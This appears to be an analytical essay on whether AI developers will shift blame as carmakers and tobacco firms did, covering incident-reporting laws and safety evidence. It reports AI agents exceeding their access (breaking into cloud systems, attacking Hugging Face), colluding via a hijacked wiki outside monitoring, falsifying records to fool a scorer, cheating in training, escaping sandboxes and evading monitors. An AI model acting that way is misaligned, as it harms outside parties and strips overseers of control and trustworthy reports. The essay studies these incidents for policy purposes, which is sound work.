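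Even so, AI developers have published more than the tobacco comparison would suggest. OpenAI admitted in a report that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the company also admitted in that report that on 19 July its agents broke into its own cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Because this breach was internal, no outside victim could have exposed it. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. It was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

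The timing reflects less well on OpenAI, which acknowledged both incidents only after others had made them public. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI claimed responsibility. In the other case, OpenAI's agents took over a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in ten years, and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 of their posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after the researchers published. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. If so, they probably knew when OpenAI released its technical report on Hugging Face ten days earlier. The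 new reporting framework appeared only after the wiki incident had become public.

OpenAI's report also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the outside investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. The investigators could therefore check the agents' actions much better than the managers'. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI also failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for its newest models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

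Tobacco companies lacked some of the reasons AI developers now have to disclose known dangers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince investors that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models are safe. A company that sells shares while concealing a known danger risks lawsuits from investors. Governments may also trust a developer more if it admits problems early.

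Such motives can produce general warnings more easily than specific admissions. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, predicted that future agents would escape human control and pay for their own computing, but this warning doesn't identify a fault in anything OpenAI has built. The account of how OpenAI's training rewarded cheating is much better evidence against the prediction of concealment, because it does identify such a fault.

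OpenAI has also departed from the usual pattern of resisting regulation. Its leaders opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. But after the break-in, the company asked the state to strengthen the narrower law that followed, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The request may be partly self-interested, since a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's rivals.

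### Counting incidents

Crash statistics helped move blame from drivers to cars because the deaths were numerous and researchers could compare them. AI incidents are also numerous. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a September report for Axios, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which advanced models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The models had escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites, created message boards and tried to get past monitors. In one case OpenAI disclosed, its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

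The cases came from internal tests as well as real use, and they include failed attempts. Most caused no known harm, and in some the company was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Developers also do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a low rate can produce a large total. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not solve any other way. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs. To compare developers, outsiders would need to know the number of runs, the kinds of task and what each company counts as an incident. Road safety researchers similarly need deaths per mile as well as total deaths.

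Reporting laws could supply some of this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California passed a reporting law, SB 53, that September, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers similar laws in New York and Illinois. The table compares the two best-documented schemes with voluntary databases.

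| Scheme | Who reports | What qualifies | Deadline | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models; the public may also report | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic damage, plus some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State officials, with an anonymised annual summary |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office |
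| Voluntary databases | Journalists, researchers and volunteers | Mostly harms that reach the news | None | Everyone |

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers set in training), death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

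A state official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. That is clearly right for the kinds of incident that require death, injury or enormous losses. It is more doubtful for deception, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, but some agents also falsified records of what they had done. The state could reply that the agents meant to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff, and that the deception did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. Either way, a law on dangerous AI produced no report on the best-known AI incident of the year. A California Assembly analysis had described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach".

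When a developer files a report, state officials keep it confidential. From 2027 they must publish an annual summary, but it will leave out identifying details, so readers won't be able to name the developer whose model misbehaved the way Nader named the Corvair.

The European rules go further. Developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. It also notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in.

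OpenAI filed a report on the hijacked German wiki, but the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The European Commission would not say when the report arrived. The duty to report also begins only when a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but another break-in might involve only unreleased models, which the duty would not cover. And a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. The Next Web points out that outside researchers found the wiki posts, which none of the monitoring then in place had caught.

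European regulators can press for more. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September it told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on its agents' attack on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company (*EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). By November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

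### Why rare catastrophes are different

Even if every incident were reported accurately, it would be easier to tell whether a safety measure prevents common incidents than rare ones. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year and a new safety standard prevents 2% of the deaths. That is 800 fewer deaths, while chance alone would typically change the total by about 280 from one year to the next. If nothing else changed, researchers could detect the improvement within a year.

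Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a safety measure halves that chance. We would expect 24 catastrophes in 2,400 years without the measure and 12 in 2,400 years with it. Chance would typically change that difference by about 6, so researchers would need records that long to be as confident as they usually want to be that the measure works. That is too long to wait, and AI models change every few months.

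Engineers in other fields handle this problem by studying near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of dangerous situations from American pilots, so investigators don't have to wait for a crash. The AI equivalent was the wiki, an outside site that agents used to talk to one another in the spring. They did little damage then, but in July hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board when they attacked Hugging Face. A law that requires reports only after actual harm will miss many such warnings.

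Near misses can also mislead. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from larger accidents. But trips and falls have different causes from explosions. Similarly, a developer could greatly reduce the number of minor sandbox escapes and learn little about whether a more capable model would cause a disaster.

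Another method is to estimate how often each safeguard fails and multiply the rates. If a sandbox, a monitor and an emergency stop each fail one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million, but only if the failures are independent, and with a capable agent they may not be. The secrets that OpenAI's agents could read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so an agent that breaks one safeguard may be able to disable the next.

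AI does have one advantage over cars, since a developer can rerun a task thousands of times, with and without a safeguard, and nobody gets hurt. Such experiments are less reliable if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and they can include only the dangers that someone has thought to simulate.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the resulting "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report sees SB 53 as a way to generate the missing evidence. The law can provide some of it, partly because large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But those summaries contain developers' own judgements, which are a poor substitute for crash statistics.

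### Changing the product or asking for care

Changing cars worked better than lecturing drivers because a collapsible steering column protects people even when they aren't paying attention. Like drivers, many AI users ignore the advice they are given.

Instructions to an agent are harder to classify because a warning can be part of the agent's design. A company can't quickly change every driver's habits, but it can change the standing instructions that every copy of its agent reads. OpenAI reduced attacks a hundredfold by changing the instructions and the surrounding software together, so nobody knows how much the wording contributed. During the ExploitGym tests, a clear instruction failed when agents couldn't complete their tasks while following it.

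Narrower permissions are more dependable, but an agent may still find another way in, as agents did with the exposed Hugging Face credentials. Containment has a similar weakness because a sandbox, unlike a steering column, has to withstand an agent that searches it for flaws. Security researchers told Mills that simple fixes would prevent parts of what happened at Hugging Face. Other researchers and executives had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because companies would have to anticipate every route an agent might try.

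Training could remove an agent's reason to look for a way out, and it changes every copy of the model. In its technical report, cited by Forlini, OpenAI said it had patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it had observed in training, but that some still slipped through as tasks became more complex. The methods it had not observed are the larger worry, because training that penalises only detected cheating may favour cheating that goes undetected. In September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until it had what it called "additional safeguards and alignment improvements".

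So the prediction probably holds, but the remedies are less permanent than they were for cars. A seat belt designed in 1968 would still restrain a driver today, but the next AI model may escape a sandbox that contained last year's.

| Prediction | Why it came true before | Does the same mechanism apply to AI? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers blame users | A user acted just before the harm | Only where there is a user | Yes for Kiro and Raine, no for Hugging Face |
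| Makers hide faults | They controlled the evidence and feared its effects | Largely, though some pressures favour disclosure | Detailed admissions, often late or incomplete |
| Counting moves blame to design | Injuries were common and comparable | For common incidents, but not for catastrophes | Large totals, few comparable rates |
| Product changes beat appeals for care | They worked however people behaved | Yes, but agents can find ways round them | Probably true, with constant upkeep |

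### Four things no older case can supply

The history of cars, guns and tobacco provides no estimate of how often AI systems will be misaligned, because none of those products pursued goals. Even a badly designed steering column couldn't look for a way around its design. Researchers must estimate the rate from experiments on AI models, and the estimate may change with each new model.

Older products are also a poor guide to the worst case. Cars kill many people, but each crash kills only those nearby, so society has time to notice even a terrible design. Copies of one AI model share the same faults, so they may fail together, or cooperate as they did against Hugging Face. The damage would depend on what the agents can reach and what they can do, and we can't learn either from crash records.

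The time available for correction is just as uncertain. Researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but the American tobacco companies did not settle with 46 states until 1998. A great many people died because of that delay, but society could still correct its course. AI developers release new models within months of each other. At OpenAI, 64 days passed between the first warning signs and the shutdown of the last research model, even though it controlled all the machines. Anyone who expects courts and regulators to catch up as they did before has to assume that no irreversible disaster will come first.

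Older cases also cannot settle whether misaligned agents or malicious people will do more harm, because the products in those cases had no goals of their own and so could be misused but not misaligned.

### An analogy about incentives

Defenders of the comparison can accept all of this and reply that they are comparing the companies' situations, not the causes of harm. In each case, they can say, a company keeps the profits from a product while other people bear much of the damage, controls most of the evidence, and finds it cheaper to criticise someone else than to change what it sells. None of those conditions requires a user. On Bartha's account of analogy, the absence of a driver therefore does not weaken the comparison if the conclusion is only that the company will resist blame.

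This is the best defence of the analogy, and it explains three things that the original version can't. Air Canada blamed its own chatbot. OpenAI asked potential victims to improve their security, and it described misalignment as a problem that every major laboratory shares. A regulator who watched only for complaints about users would have missed all three.

But this defence makes the prediction impossible to refute if blaming users, agents, attackers, rivals or victims confirms it and a frank admission counts as clever public relations. Its defenders should specify what conduct would refute it. A reasonable test is whether a developer identifies its own decisions as a cause before outsiders force it to, and then pays for the harm or changes the product. OpenAI passes part of this test in its account of its training but fails it in its handling of the wiki.

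AI developers' incentives also differ from carmakers'. A carmaker loses little when a customer crashes, but a developer with misaligned agents may be their first victim, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into its own cloud systems. This gives developers a reason to fix misalignment that carmakers never had for fixing steering columns. That incentive gives outsiders less protection when an agent serves its developer well and harms only other people.

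Even where the incentives match, they predict only how a company will behave, not whether its excuse is false or a better design exists. Seat belts were already available when carmakers were blaming drivers, but nobody yet has a proven method of preventing misalignment.

### How critics choose their cases

A more damaging objection is that the famous cases are famous because the blame later shifted from users to makers. Suppose makers blame users in 100 disputes and are wrong in 20 of them. If campaigners cite 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 80, someone who learns from the cited cases will think makers are wrong 75% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

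Even the Corvair is a less clear case than its reputation suggests. In 1972 NHTSA published tests of the early models Nader had attacked and concluded that they were no more likely to lose control or roll over than comparable cars of the time. Nader disputed the findings. Blame for gun deaths never shifted to manufacturers. The United States records tens of thousands of these deaths every year, but in 2005 Congress protected makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Frequent, well-recorded injuries are evidently not enough to shift legal responsibility to a manufacturer.

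The objection succeeds against anyone who treats the older cases as a sample. AI developers can fairly ask that each of their complaints about users be examined on its merits, and the objection removes much of the support for predicting that blame will eventually reach them. It doesn't help them with the Hugging Face break-in, because they had no user to blame.

User error does little to weaken the case for changing a product. In the 1980s, American drivers reported that their Audi 5000s had surged forward without warning, and Audi blamed them for pressing the wrong pedal. In 1989, NHTSA concluded that pedal mistakes explained most such incidents, in Audis and other cars. By then Audi had already recalled the cars to fit a lock that kept the gear lever in park until the driver pressed the brake, which made the mistake much harder to repeat.
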